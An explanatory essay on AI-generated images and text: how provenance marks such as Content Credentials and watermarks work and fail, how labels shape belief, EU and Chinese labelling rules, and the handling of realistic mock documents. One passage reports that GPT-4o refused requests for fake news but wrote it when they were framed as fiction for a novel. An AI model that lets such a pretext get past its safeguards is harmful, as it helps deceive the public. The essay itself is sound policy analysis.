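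A model can't report every choice it makes, since every picture contains details that nobody requested. Work on prompt rewriting suggests a workable limit. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a method that rewrites a prompt only if the resulting image is unsafe, and that keeps as much of the original idea as possible. The rewriter for *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), an open image model, is meant to clarify vague instructions such as "add a title" but leave clear prompts essentially unchanged. By that standard, a model could fill gaps such as the colour of the children's coats without comment, but would tell users when it changes something they specified, such as the town, the mosque or the look of a phone photo.

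Telling users that their prompt was changed can be technically simple. Microsoft's Azure cloud service returns DALL·E 3's rewritten prompt to developers in a field called "revised_prompt". The person who typed the request sees it only if the developer's app displays it, and must then compare it with the original to find the change. A sentence such as "I left out your town's name" is easier to understand and gives the volunteer a chance to object before the committee meets.

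## What labels, metadata and watermarks achieve

A chat message explaining what the model changed will reach the volunteer but not the town group. People in the group can learn where the picture came from only if that information stays with the picture, either in a visible label or as a *provenance signal*, which is information about a file's origin that is attached to or embedded in the file. The two main provenance signals are Content Credentials, a signed record stored in the file, and SynthID, an invisible watermark.

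### How each one works

A visible label is a line of text or a logo that people can read without a special tool. The model can print it into the picture, or a platform can show it next to the post. A platform's label, like a caption, isn't included when someone copies the picture.

Content Credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When ChatGPT makes a picture, OpenAI's software records who issued the file and how it was made, along with a digital fingerprint of the picture's data. It then signs the record with a secret key. A checking program verifies the signature and compares the recorded fingerprint with one it calculates from the picture. The check fails if somebody has altered the picture or the record without signing it again.

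The record can be detailed. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, includes a sample result that gives the issuing company, the model and the time of generation to the second. The result doesn't give the prompt or the user's name, and OpenAI tells developers not to infer either. According to OpenAI, camera makers and news organisations are adopting the same standard, so a real photograph can carry Content Credentials too.

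Metadata can be lost because it is separate from the visible picture. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and resizing the picture or converting it to another format can also destroy it. A platform may discard it unintentionally when compressing uploads to save space.

SynthID marks a picture with a pattern in its pixels that people can't see but a detector can recognise. A screenshot loses the signed record but copies the pixels, so the watermark may survive. But the watermark carries much less information than the record. In OpenAI's sample result for a detected watermark, the fields for the model and the date are empty. Compression and cropping can weaken the pattern, and people can also remove it deliberately.

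| Signal | What it can tell people | After a crop | After a screenshot | After someone saves and reposts the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words printed in the picture | Anything that fits, including "proposed visit" | Lost if that part is cut off | Kept | Kept |
| Platform's label on a post | Usually only that AI was involved | Not affected, but not part of the picture | Lost unless it is in the shot | Lost unless the new platform adds its own |
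| Content Credentials | Who issued the file, which tool made it, and when | Often lost, unless the editing program signs a new record | Lost | Often lost |
| SynthID | That a participating company's tool made or edited the picture | May weaken | May survive | May survive, though compression can weaken it |

The two invisible signals inform only people who check.

### OpenAI's checking tool

OpenAI has attached Content Credentials to its images since 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface, and released a preview of a public tool that checks for both signals. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the two complement each other, because Content Credentials hold more detail and the watermark lasts better. In July OpenAI extended the watermark and the tool to audio,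 and let developers build the check into their own products. In October it began extending the work to text in the EU. The tool requires only a file, and now also accepts PDFs.

If the tool finds either signal, that is strong evidence that OpenAI's tools generated the image. OpenAI says errors are rare. Fact-checkers traced the picture of the veiled airport agent this way.

But a positive result doesn't show how much of the picture is invented. Suppose the fire brigade's press officer uses ChatGPT to brighten a real photograph of the open day. The edited file comes from OpenAI's image model, so it presumably carries the same watermark as a picture of a scene that never took place. A resident who runs it through the tool could accuse the brigade of faking an event that hundreds of people attended.

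A negative result is very little evidence of how a picture was made. The picture may have lost its signed record, or its watermark may have degraded. The picture may also come from an older OpenAI model that added no supported signal, or from another company's model, which the tool would miss because it recognises only OpenAI's signals. OpenAI therefore tells developers to treat "not detected" as missing evidence and never as proof that a person made the picture.

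A rough calculation shows how little the result should change anyone's mind. Suppose the press officer thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is generated. Suppose also that a third of generated pictures come from OpenAI's tools, and that the checker still recognises 80% of those after they have circulated. It will then miss about 73% of all generated pictures:

1 − (1/3 × 0.80) = 0.733

If it never flags a real photograph, the chance that the picture is generated after a negative result is

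(0.5 × 0.733) / (0.5 × 0.733 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.42

So the check lowers the press officer's estimate only from 50% to 42%. These figures are invented, but the drop will be small as long as many generated pictures come from other companies or lose their signals. A better way to defend a real photograph is to keep the original file, with any credentials the camera adds.

The 80% is also a guess. OpenAI says that watermarks can survive screenshots, but its announcement doesn't report how often. Wu and colleagues recommend that model providers publish survival rates with "explicit denominators", meaning they should report how many files they tested as well as how many kept their signal. Without such figures, outsiders can't tell whether the invisible signals are usually still there when a third or fourth person shares a picture.

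### What platforms do with the signals

Even an intact signal helps ordinary viewers only if the platform reads it and shows them something. Two tests from 2025 suggest that platforms often did neither.

For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), the Washington Post made a video with OpenAI's Sora, which attached Content Credentials, and posted it on eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers the video was not real, in a description they had to open. Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger test for *Tech platforms promised to label AI content* (2025). It posted 516 generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them.

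The Post's test used a single video, so it can't provide a reliable rate for any platform. Indicator's figure is more informative, but it combines several generators and platforms. A low score could mean that a file arrived without a signal or that the platform ignored one. Both tests took place before OpenAI adopted SynthID. In May 2026, according to Wu and colleagues, YouTube made its disclosures more prominent and began to automatically label synthetic videos it detected if the uploader had not disclosed them. Either test might therefore give better results if repeated today.

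A label informs a viewer only if the metadata or watermark survives, the platform looks for it, the platform decides to display a label, and the viewer notices. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, a viewer would learn of the picture's origin in only 41% of cases (0.8⁴). A picture in a private chat or a forwarded slide deck may have no platform label.

People miss labels in plain view. In June 2025 an eight-second clip appeared to show a television reporter in Mexico City watching a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole. It had the logo of Veo, Google's video generator, in the bottom right corner, and also carried a SynthID watermark. People still took it for real news, according to *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) by Annie Lab, a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong. A month later a video of a glass bridge shattering under tourists went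 viral, although its creator had stated in the description that it was made with AI for entertainment (Schenk, *AI Video Shows Glass Bridge Collapsing After Woman Falls*, 2025).

These examples show that an accurate label can still leave some viewers confused about whether content is real. They don't show that labels are useless, because fact-checkers write about the viewers who were confused and not about those who saw the Veo logo and understood what it meant.

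### How labels change belief and sharing

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw news headlines, some labeled "AI-generated", and rated how accurate each one was and how willing they were to share it. The label lowered both ratings, whether the headline was true or false and whether a person or a model had written it.

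The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false". Participants were wary partly because they assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, without human supervision. A modest loss of belief would be welcome for the fire brigade picture, but the same label would also make the brigade's brightened photograph of its real open day less credible, even though it is a true record.

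That experiment used text headlines, and a picture may be more persuasive. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fabricated video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, after warning some of them that it was a deepfake. Across three experiments, the warnings reduced the video's influence but did not remove it, and some people who believed the warning still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. A fire crew on a friendly visit is much less memorable than a confession, so the effect may be weaker there. Still, the finding suggests that a resident could read "AI-generated", believe it, and still come away with the impression that the brigade has been visiting mosques.

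Labels can also change how people judge unlabeled content. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed 5,271 people true and false headlines and, for some participants, attached fact-checkers' warnings to some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but participants who saw warnings also rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than a control group that saw no warnings did. They seem to have assumed that an unmarked headline had passed a check. A second experiment with 1,568 people found the same pattern in which headlines participants would consider sharing. When the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, the effect disappeared, because a missing mark no longer implied that somebody had checked the headline.

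Those warnings concerned truth, not the use of AI, so the result may not carry over fully. If it does, a platform that labels three generated pictures in ten may lead its users to expect labels, and the other seven will then look more like photographs. Cameras that sign their pictures are a rough equivalent of the remedy from the second experiment, but they would help only if many real photographs were visibly marked as signed.

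### Origin is not truth

The fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing is the clearest case of a false claim appearing alongside a label. Wu and colleagues cite a report, attributed to the state broadcaster CCTV and the newspaper People's Daily, that the authorities detained the video's publisher for six days despite the AI label on the post.

A similar video circulated in July 2026. It showed a bus hanging below the Nansha Bridge in southern China after breaking through the railing, and then a small truck falling onto it. The Beijing News' *“公交车从南沙大桥上冲出”系AI生成的假视频* (2026) reports that no such accident had happened and that traffic was running normally. The newspaper's evidence included the distorted lettering of the bridge's name and a watermark in the bottom right corner identifying the generator as Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant. The watermark helped the newspaper correct the story,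 although it had not prevented the story from attracting attention.

Chinese police treat the false claim as the offence. In November 2026 the Ministry of Public Security published ten cases of AI-generated rumours, including one in which a user surnamed Ma made a video of a glass-bottomed bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing and added a caption advising people to stay at home. Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that police took "criminal compulsory measures" against Ma, but doesn't mention whether the video had a label. The Chongqing case suggests that a label would not have protected Ma much.

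A positive watermark check does not establish that the scene in a picture is false. In July 2026 a picture circulated that appeared to show a Hong Kong legislator squatting while speaking at a committee meeting. Annie Lab's *網傳陳穎欣立會蹲坐發言圖片實經AI篡改* describes two checks. The picture contained a SynthID watermark, which showed that somebody had used an AI model on it, but that would also be true of a real photograph that someone had sharpened with AI. The official recording showed that the scene was false, because the legislator had spoken from a seat.

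OpenAI states on its help page that its tool doesn't confirm whether an image is accurate or "presented in the correct context", and the committee member posted the slide in the wrong context.

### Who must label what in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides transparency obligations between the company that offers a generator and the organisation that uses it. Its definition of a deep fake covers places, entities and events as well as people. The resemblance must be appreciable but need not be exact, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) transparency obligations*. A wrong badge on the fire engine would therefore probably not exclude the picture.

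The labelling duties are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain who must meet each one.

The provider, such as OpenAI, must mark its system's output in a form that software can read, and must also offer a way to detect the mark. This duty covers almost all generated pictures, not only deep fakes. Tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's input are exempt, as are systems that the law authorises for police work. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had a grace period for the marking duty, which ended only recently, on 2 December 2026.

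The deployer, or professional user, must visibly disclose deep fakes and some published text. Authorised police use is again exempt. If a work is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional, the deployer must still disclose that it contains generated material, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil it.

The exemption for personal use covers deep fakes on a family Christmas card, in the Commission's example, though the company behind the generator must still mark them invisibly. The exemption does not cover people who regularly earn money from the activity or act on behalf of a professional deployer. A content farm that posts invented scenes from Nazi camps for advertising income would therefore normally have to label any that count as deep fakes. This duty can also apply to a farm outside the EU, because the Commission counts posting deep fakes on the globally accessible internet as foreseeing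 their use in the Union.

Platforms that only pass on other people's content have no duty under Article 50. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels and to help people detect generated content, and other laws may require more of them.

The fire brigade picture can therefore reach the town group carrying only OpenAI's invisible marks. Had the town council made the same picture for its website, it would have had to disclose that the picture was AI-generated.

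The marking duty does less for casual viewers than it may seem to. The Act requires people to receive the information by their "first exposure" to the content. For machine-readable marks, the Commission interprets this as when someone decides to check a file and opens the detection tool. A provider can therefore comply even if nobody in the town group ever receives the information, as long as they could have checked.

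People who do check pictures should eventually need fewer tools. The Commission wants providers to use publicly available detection standards, ideally ones that work on the user's own device. Until these exist, providers may use their own tools, but those must work with other companies' tools. Someone with a suspicious picture would not have to guess whether OpenAI or Google had made it.

The Commission says that the Act's transparency duties apply to open-source AI systems, but not to a company that releases only a model. It encourages such companies to build in marking, but the duty falls on whoever turns the model into a product. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home for personal use may therefore produce unmarked pictures without anyone breaking Article 50.

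The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation. Companies can also follow a code of practice on marking and labelling, which the Commission published on 10 June 2026. Independent experts drew up the code (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). It is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply, if the authorities have assessed it as adequate.

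### China's broader duties

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), in force since 1 September 2025, requires companies that offer generators to put a visible label on realistic output and an invisible one in the file's metadata. People who post generated content must declare it. Platforms must check uploads for the metadata and tell viewers when they find it. If the metadata is missing but the user has declared the content or the platform detects signs of generation, the platform must label it as possibly or apparently generated.

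| Who | EU (Article 50) | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company that offers the generator | Machine-readable mark and a means of detection | Visible label and metadata label |
| Organisation that publishes a deep fake it made | Visible disclosure | Declaration when posting |
| Private person who posts a picture they made | None | Declaration when posting |
| Platform | None, but encouragement to preserve marks | Check for metadata and show a label |

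The Chinese rules would give the town group's platform responsibilities, and the volunteer's slide would probably have had a visible label from the start. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* (2026) describes a similarly harmless case. In August 2025 Wang Hao, a guesthouse owner in Lanzhou who drives a cheap van, posted a generated video of a new Maybach. Friends congratulated him, and some asked for loans. Wang told Xinhua that people would not have believed the video a month later, when it would have needed a label. That may be true of his friends, but the Nansha Bridge video attracted attention despite its visible watermark.

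Compliance is also incomplete. Regulators penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items in one campaign, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). These totals include impersonation and fabricated incidents, so they don't show how many items only lacked a label. In April 2026, almost eight months after the rules took effect, the regulator also acted against three apps, including the video editor CapCut, for failing to label generated content properly, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026).

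## Realistic written material: mock news reports, notices and testimony

The EU's rule on deep fakes covers only images, audio and video, so it would not cover a short newspaper story about the mosque visit if the volunteer had asked for one instead of a picture. The assistant might have written that firefighters from Station Road visited on Saturday and quoted a watch manager, Karen Hill, saying "the children all wanted a turn with the helmet", when both the visit and Karen Hill were invented.

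### How text comes to look like a record

Several conventions make a text look like a record, and each implies that somebody did some work. A dateline, the place and date at the head of a news report, suggests that a reporter was there. A letterhead suggests that an organisation approved the wording, and quotation marks suggest that somebody heard the words. Naming an official suggests that readers could check with that person. First-person testimony implies only that the writer was present, and often there is no other evidence. A model can produce all of these as easily as any other text.

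Unlike the picture of the visit, a news report contains its own claim, including who, where and when. Because the model writes that claim, it can judge fairly well what a reader would believe, but it still can't tell whether anyone will pass the text off as real.

Text is also easier than an image to separate from the labels that show it is fiction. Someone can copy two paragraphs of a story without the title, the byline or the words "a short story", and the pasted text has no cropped edge to suggest that something is missing.

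Refusing to write realistic text prevents less deception than refusing to make realistic images. Few people could fake a convincing photograph by hand, but anyone who has read a few press releases can write one in fifteen minutes. A model mainly adds speed, volume and the correct format for people who don't know it. Novelists have also used invented letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings for centuries, so a model that treated every invented dateline as suspicious would block a lot of ordinary creative writing.

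Text has no good equivalent of the watercolour, either, because plain prose about an invented visit looks the same as plain prose about a real one. The wording has to make it clear that the visit is fictional if readers are meant to know.

### What readers believe

People can mistake satire for real news once it spreads beyond its source. Ohio State News' *Too many people think satirical news is real* describes a 2019 survey. Every two weeks for six months, researchers picked ten of the most widely shared false political stories and asked more than 800 Americans whether claims based on them were true. Of the 120 falsehoods, 23 came from The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, and at least 15% of Republicans confidently believed each of eight of those. Nine came from The Onion, including a story that Kellyanne Conway, then a White House adviser, had questioned the value of the rule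 of law. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that story was true.

The researchers asked about the claims, not the articles, so these figures don't show how many people misread satire. Some respondents may have found a claim plausible without ever seeing the story. But people who hear a satirical claim second-hand haven't seen the article either, so belief in the claim may be the more useful measure when satire recirculates.

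The same team also compared ways of flagging false posts and found that the label "satire" was "uniquely effective", making people less likely to believe or share a story. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), where participants read a news article about a policy, an AI label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, but readers of invented news most need to know that it's invented, and they can learn that from "satire" but not from "AI-generated".

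Knowing the subject helps both readers and models recognise satire. *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026), a pilot study, found that models identified satirical techniques more accurately in an American source than in an Australian one. A model may have even more trouble judging whether a joke about one town's council will be obvious to people elsewhere.

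Readers also seem unable to tell generated news from human writing. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had 1,054 people rate news fragments on two scales, one for whether a person or a machine wrote them and one for whether they were legitimate or fake. Ratings of machine-written and human-written fragments overlapped almost completely on both. Fragments from each of the six models averaged between 0.44 and 0.55 on the first scale, where 0.5 is the midpoint.

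This evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the fragments came from machines, which left very few human ones for comparison. The counts also conflict. The paper reports 2,318 ratings in total, but 1,054 people who each rated at least five fragments would have produced more than 5,000.

Local knowledge may not help readers spot fake news. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) tested readers from South Africa and elsewhere on news about South Africa. The South Africans were better at recognising true stories but worse at spotting fakes written by GPT-4o, apparently because they were more trusting in general. The finding is preliminary, but if it holds for towns as well as countries, residents might be the easiest people to mislead about their own council.

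### Three requests

A trainer asks for a press release from a real homelessness charity, so that new press officers can practise shortening it. A fully realistic version would quote the charity's actual director on a new night shelter. The model can keep the charity, the format and the length, and give the news to invented people in an invented place:

> The Exampleton shelter will open in March. "We expect 40 guests on the first night," said Sam Sample, who plays the charity's spokesperson in this exercise.

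The first clue is in the quotation, the part people are most likely to copy, and the text attributes no words to the director. Trainees who shorten the text will probably cut the remark about the exercise, so the town's name is more likely to remain. The clues make the exercise less realistic, which hardly matters for practice in editing. It would matter a great deal in a lesson on spotting false press releases, where the trainer needs a version without clues and has to keep it in the classroom.

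A writer asks for a short story in the form of a news report about the real council of their town. The model can make the opening impossible:

> The council voted seven to four on Tuesday to abolish February. By Wednesday morning the month had gone, and so had the minutes.

This keeps the real council and the flat tone of a local paper. A realistic plot, such as the secret sale of a park, needs a different clue. The model could set the story in 2061 or have a narrator interrupt the report. Either clue would reveal the fiction early, which would ruin a story that the writer wants readers to believe until the last paragraph. For that kind of story, the model could leave the prose alone and put "a short story" under the title, but that label is easily lost when someone copies the text.

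Fiction is also a known pretext for getting a model to write deceptive text. The South African experiment needed fake news, and GPT-4o rejected direct requests for it but complied when the prompt described the text as fiction for a novel. If the model builds in a clue that the text is invented, a novelist can still use the draft, but someone who wants to deceive has to edit it first. This is only a small obstacle because deleting a sentence takes no skill, so the clue, like a printed mark on a picture, mostly prevents accidental deception.

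The third request comes from a teacher-training course, which wants a Roma mother's first-person account of her son's first week at a new school. Its tone is gentle, but it may be the hardest of the three to correct later. A council has minutes and a charity has a press office, while nobody keeps a record of one family's week. Readers may also treat the account as evidence about Roma families in general, and if they later learn that a model wrote it, they may doubt the next genuine one. The model can change "I" to "you":

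> You are Mirela. On Monday your son's new teacher stops at his name on the register, and you wait to see whether she will ask him how to say it.

The trainees still see the classroom from the mother's side, and most sentences copied from the text will still read like an exercise. The text loses the authority of someone who was there. An invented account shouldn't have that authority, but trainees may find the exercise less moving without it. A course that needs a real witness would do better with a published account by a Roma parent, which the model could help find. In a novel, the second person would often be the wrong choice, and "I" in a chapter with a named character is ordinary fiction.

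### Notices and screenshots

Some images are mainly text, such as a notice on a door or a screenshot of a chat. Unlike copied text, they keep their letterhead when people share them. Image models used to garble long passages, but OpenAI's April 2026 system card, *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, lists dense text among the new model's major improvements.

That same month, two Chinese news outlets, Jiemian News and The Paper, tested such models on corporate announcements. According to Wu and colleagues, the outlets' examples included a poster announcing a false executive appointment and a forged statement that a company was being dissolved. Both outlets also tested chat screenshots and tried to replace the portraits, names and dates in pictures of identity documents by conversing with the model. The reports show that such fabrications are possible, but they don't measure how often a model gets a document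 right or how often people try to deceive anyone this way.

Existing rules forbid forged identity documents. The appointment poster is closer to the fire brigade picture, because it is cheerful and asks nobody for money. Wu and colleagues point out that institutional formatting can make a fabricated notice look routine. They advise recipients to confirm a notice with its issuer rather than trust the logo, seal or reference number. That is sensible advice for a supplier who reads that a customer is closing down, but a resident who reads that bin collections are moving to Thursday probably won't check.

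A designer who wants to try out a layout for that notice doesn't need a real day. The model can write "Your collection will move to [DAY] from [DATE]" under the council's logo, and the brackets will still show in a screenshot. The notice won't look finished, but the designer can fill in the blanks once the council has decided.

### The EU's duty to disclose published text

The AI Act requires deployers to disclose that text is AI-generated or manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. In its guidelines, the European Commission says that text is published when a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. Sharing text in a small, closed messaging group or on a company's internal network doesn't count. Matters of public interest can be local, and one of the Commission's examples is a newspaper website's AI-generated summary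 of an article about a town council's decision.

The training press release would therefore need no disclosure while it stays within the course. The invented testimony probably would if a campaign group published it on its website as evidence of how schools treat Roma families. It is less clear whether the short story would need disclosure. The Commission says the duty doesn't cover AI-generated fantasy novels, because they don't aim to inform the public. But it counts communicating opinions as informing, and a satirical report about a council may communicate opinions. Satirical deep fakes need only a lighter form of disclosure, but the rule for text has no such option.

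Publishers don't have to disclose anything if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The review must deal with the substance and include at least a fact-check. A spell-check or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The exception no longer applies if an AI system makes substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The Commission also says contact details for whoever is responsible should be easy to find.

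The exception replaces the label with someone readers can complain to. It shouldn't protect a publisher who knowingly runs an invented council report, since that publisher could hardly claim to have checked the facts. Those who ignore the labelling duty risk a penalty of 3% of turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI content rules force publishers to label*.

Either rule could apply to the same false notice, depending on its form. If it is published as text on a website, it needs disclosure unless an editor has reviewed it. A realistic picture of the notice pinned to the town hall door may be a deep fake, which needs disclosure even if an editor has reviewed it.

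### Marking text

On 5 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it was extending its provenance signals to text in the EU. ChatGPT's answers there now contain a watermark called textGrain, and developers anywhere can switch it on for their own products. The watermark is a pattern in the choice of words, not hidden characters, so it can survive copying and pasting.

A language model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. OpenAI explains on its help page that textGrain creates several adjusted sets of these probabilities, which favour different tokens but average out to the original set. A secret key selects one of the adjusted sets, and the model picks the token at random from that set.

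A detector with the key can then give each token a number *Y* between 0 and 1, which tends to be higher in watermarked text. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) sets out the test that OpenAI's technical report proposed, which adds up a score for all *n* tokens:

T = −Σ log(1 − *Y*ₜ), for *t* = 1 to *n*

In text without the watermark, each token adds 1 to the score on average, so 200 tokens should score about 200, though chance will push some texts higher. If the token scores are independent, the threshold must be about 234, or 1.17 per token, to wrongly flag only 1% of unmarked texts. For 800 tokens, the threshold falls to about 1.08 per token. A faint watermark can therefore be detectable in a long article but not in a short notice.

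OpenAI tested detection in all 24 official EU languages, using 500 prompts translated from English. At the same 1% rate of false alarms, the detector recognised from 42.2% of the watermarked texts in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, so it missed almost a third even in its best language. OpenAI could raise the rates that were below 60% by strengthening the watermark. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* concludes that the watermark's design makes detection harder. OpenAI chose the design partly to keep answers to the same prompt varied, and says that in its own tests the design did as well as SynthID's text version or better.

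The EU's code of practice doesn't require watermarks in outputs shorter than 200 tokens, or about 150 words in English. Many public notices are shorter than that, as are most quotations and all three sample passages above. Translation or heavy paraphrasing can remove the watermark from longer texts. If someone pastes ChatGPT's words into a letterhead template and photographs the screen, the picture has no image watermark because a phone made it. To check the words, somebody would have to type them out and have access to a text detector.

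Few people can use OpenAI's text detector. The company's public checking tool doesn't accept plain text, and only research, academic and similar institutions can apply to use the detector. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026), a study of the statistical validity of ten watermarks, had to rebuild it from OpenAI's technical report. A local newspaper with a suspicious press release would probably not qualify for access.

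According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company watermarks text from supported Claude models worldwide, and media organisations and fact-checkers can apply to use its detector. The mark can also appear on text that Claude only proofread or translated, so a charity's genuine press release could test positive if Claude translated it from Polish.

Companies have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work together, according to Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. Until then, a newspaper may have to ask each company separately about a doubtful notice, and a 100-word notice may be too short for any of them to answer reliably.

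## Where the line should fall

Marks can show that a picture or text came from a model, but they don't determine which requests the model should fulfil as asked. People disagree about that largely because they disagree about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, which could be the user, the company, the people who see the picture or the people it appears to show.

### Four positions

Some people would let models draw anything legal and punish whoever lies about the result. This puts the blame on the person who makes the false claim and leaves honest users unrestricted. Penalizing people for the images they make can punish someone who was honest about them. In March 2023 Eliot Higgins, who founded Bellingcat, used Midjourney to make pictures of an imaginary arrest of Donald Trump, and he said in his Twitter thread that they were AI-generated. Lajka and Marcelo (2023), in *That photo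 of Trump being tackled by police isn’t what you think*, report that an Instagram post then shared some of them as genuine and collected more than 79,000 likes. Higgins said that Midjourney had locked him out because of the pictures.

But punishment applies only to people who lie, and the committee member who posted the fire brigade picture wasn't lying. Punishment also comes after the picture has spread, and a company or a court can do little about a sharer it can't identify.

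A stricter position is that models shouldn't make realistic pictures of real subjects at all. *The Fair Imagery Manifesto*, by Fairpicture, a Swiss organisation that promotes ethical photography, says, "If an image looks like documentation of reality, it must be reality." A similar rule has bound UN peacekeeping staff since 1 June 2026. The test in the UN Department of Peace Operations' *The Use of AI-Generated Audiovisual Content* (2026) is whether people could reasonably take the content as showing real people, places or events, and staff must not use it if the answer is unclear. They also may not share other people's photorealistic AI content in their official capacity, which the companies' policies mostly don't cover.

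The best argument for strictness is that trust in pictures is shared. Jumbert (2025), in *Trust, authenticity and the representation of suffering*, argues that aid organisations should stop deciding image by image, because one organisation's misleading picture can reduce trust in everyone's photographs. An organisation that considers only its own reputation will therefore use too many misleading pictures.

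The UN's rule suits an organisation that can send photographers and whose missions depend on its reputation. A general-purpose model also serves people planning a cabin or writing a novel, and the same rule would forbid many uses that mislead no one. Even the UN allows realistic training simulations if they carry a persistent label and stay inside the organisation. A model can add the label but can't control where people share the file.

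Allowing realistic pictures but marking them avoids most of these losses, but marks get lost and viewers overlook them. During the American government shutdown of October 2025, a generated video showed airport security staff waving passengers through unchecked. According to Lead Stories' *Video Of TSA Agents Waving Passengers Through Unchecked Because Of Government Shutdown* (2025), early versions had a watermark identifying the video as AI-made, yet an Instagram user still posted the clip as evidence that the system was crumbling. A defender of marks can reply that they barely inconvenience most users, so a mark that survives only half the time is still worth adding.

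The remaining position leaves checking to recipients. For consequential decisions, Wu and colleagues recommend authenticated source records and confirmation through an independent channel. That is good advice for a bank or a newsroom, and it works whichever model made the picture. Joaquín Abela, who runs the stock photo site Freepik, goes much further. In the Guardian article *AI-generated ‘poverty porn’ fake images being used by aid agencies*, Down (2025) reports him saying that media consumers, not platforms like his, are responsible for the use of extreme AI-generated pictures of poverty.

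Leaving recipients to work out which images are real is hard on people whose pictures are authentic. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Rigot, 2026) describes a photograph of rows of small graves in Minab, Iran, where American strikes hit a school in February 2026. Some opposition accounts abroad called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed that it was authentic. The paper also describes Saeed Ismail, a displaced man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Strangers who had learned that garbled text is a sign of AI accused him of being an AI creation because the lettering on his blanket was garbled, although misspelled English is common on cheap textiles.

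A company can combine these positions by marking every picture, suspending users who deceive people and advising recipients to check. It still has to choose a default for realistic pictures of real subjects when nothing suggests bad intent.

### Amnesty's pictures and the debate over aid campaigns

The strict position is hardest to defend when a generated picture might protect someone. In April 2023, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch posted three generated pictures on Twitter to mark two years since the start of Colombia's National Strike, a wave of protests that the police met with violence. One showed police dragging away a woman draped in the Colombian flag. Each picture had a small note in the corner that read "Illustrations produced by artificial intelligence".

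In a statement quoted in Vice's *Amnesty Uses Warped, AI-Generated Images to Portray Police Brutality in Colombia* (2023), Amnesty said that many protesters had covered their faces because they feared the security forces, and that those who had shown their faces were still at risk. Amnesty told Gizmodo that it had consulted partner organisations in Colombia, and that many of the abuses took place in the dark after the security forces had cut off the electricity. So Amnesty wanted the images to hide protesters' identities and show events that cameras had probably missed.

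Amnesty also said that it never meant the pictures to pass for photographs, and that it had used vivid colours and left imperfections in to set them apart. But viewers can't tell whether an imperfection, such as the wrong order of the stripes on the Colombian flag, is deliberate or careless.

Sam Gregory, who leads the human rights group WITNESS, told Gizmodo that the pictures did more harm than good. WITNESS had spent five years talking to activists and journalists who faced pressure to "prove real" because their genuine footage was dismissed as fake. Amnesty later removed the pictures. One of its directors, Erika Guevara Rosas, said the criticism should not distract from support for the victims, according to USA Art News' *Amnesty International Faces Backlash From Photographers for Creating A.I.-Generated Images of Protestors*.

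Gregory's objection holds even if nobody mistook the pictures for photographs. A government that wants to dismiss real footage of police violence can point out that a respected human rights organisation has published invented scenes of it. A label doesn't remove that risk, and may make it easier to prove that the scenes were invented.

Amnesty's legitimate concern for the protesters justified hiding their faces, but it did not justify imitating photography, since a drawing would have hidden them just as well. Vice notes that thousands of real photographs of the protests existed. Amnesty also had an interview in the same campaign with Leidy Cadena Torres, who lost an eye during the protests and later sought asylum in Norway.

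A stronger case comes from the Australian detention camps on Manus and Nauru, where journalists could not take pictures and detainees had no means to. The law firm Maurice Blackburn had collected statements from former detainees for a lawsuit that did not go ahead. It then worked with an advertising agency to generate pictures from the statements for an online exhibition. Few photographs existed that these pictures could displace, and they introduced the public to testimony that might otherwise have stayed in the firm's files. Jumbert still doubts that the pictures can work as documentation, because viewers who have learned to distrust images may also distrust the testimony.

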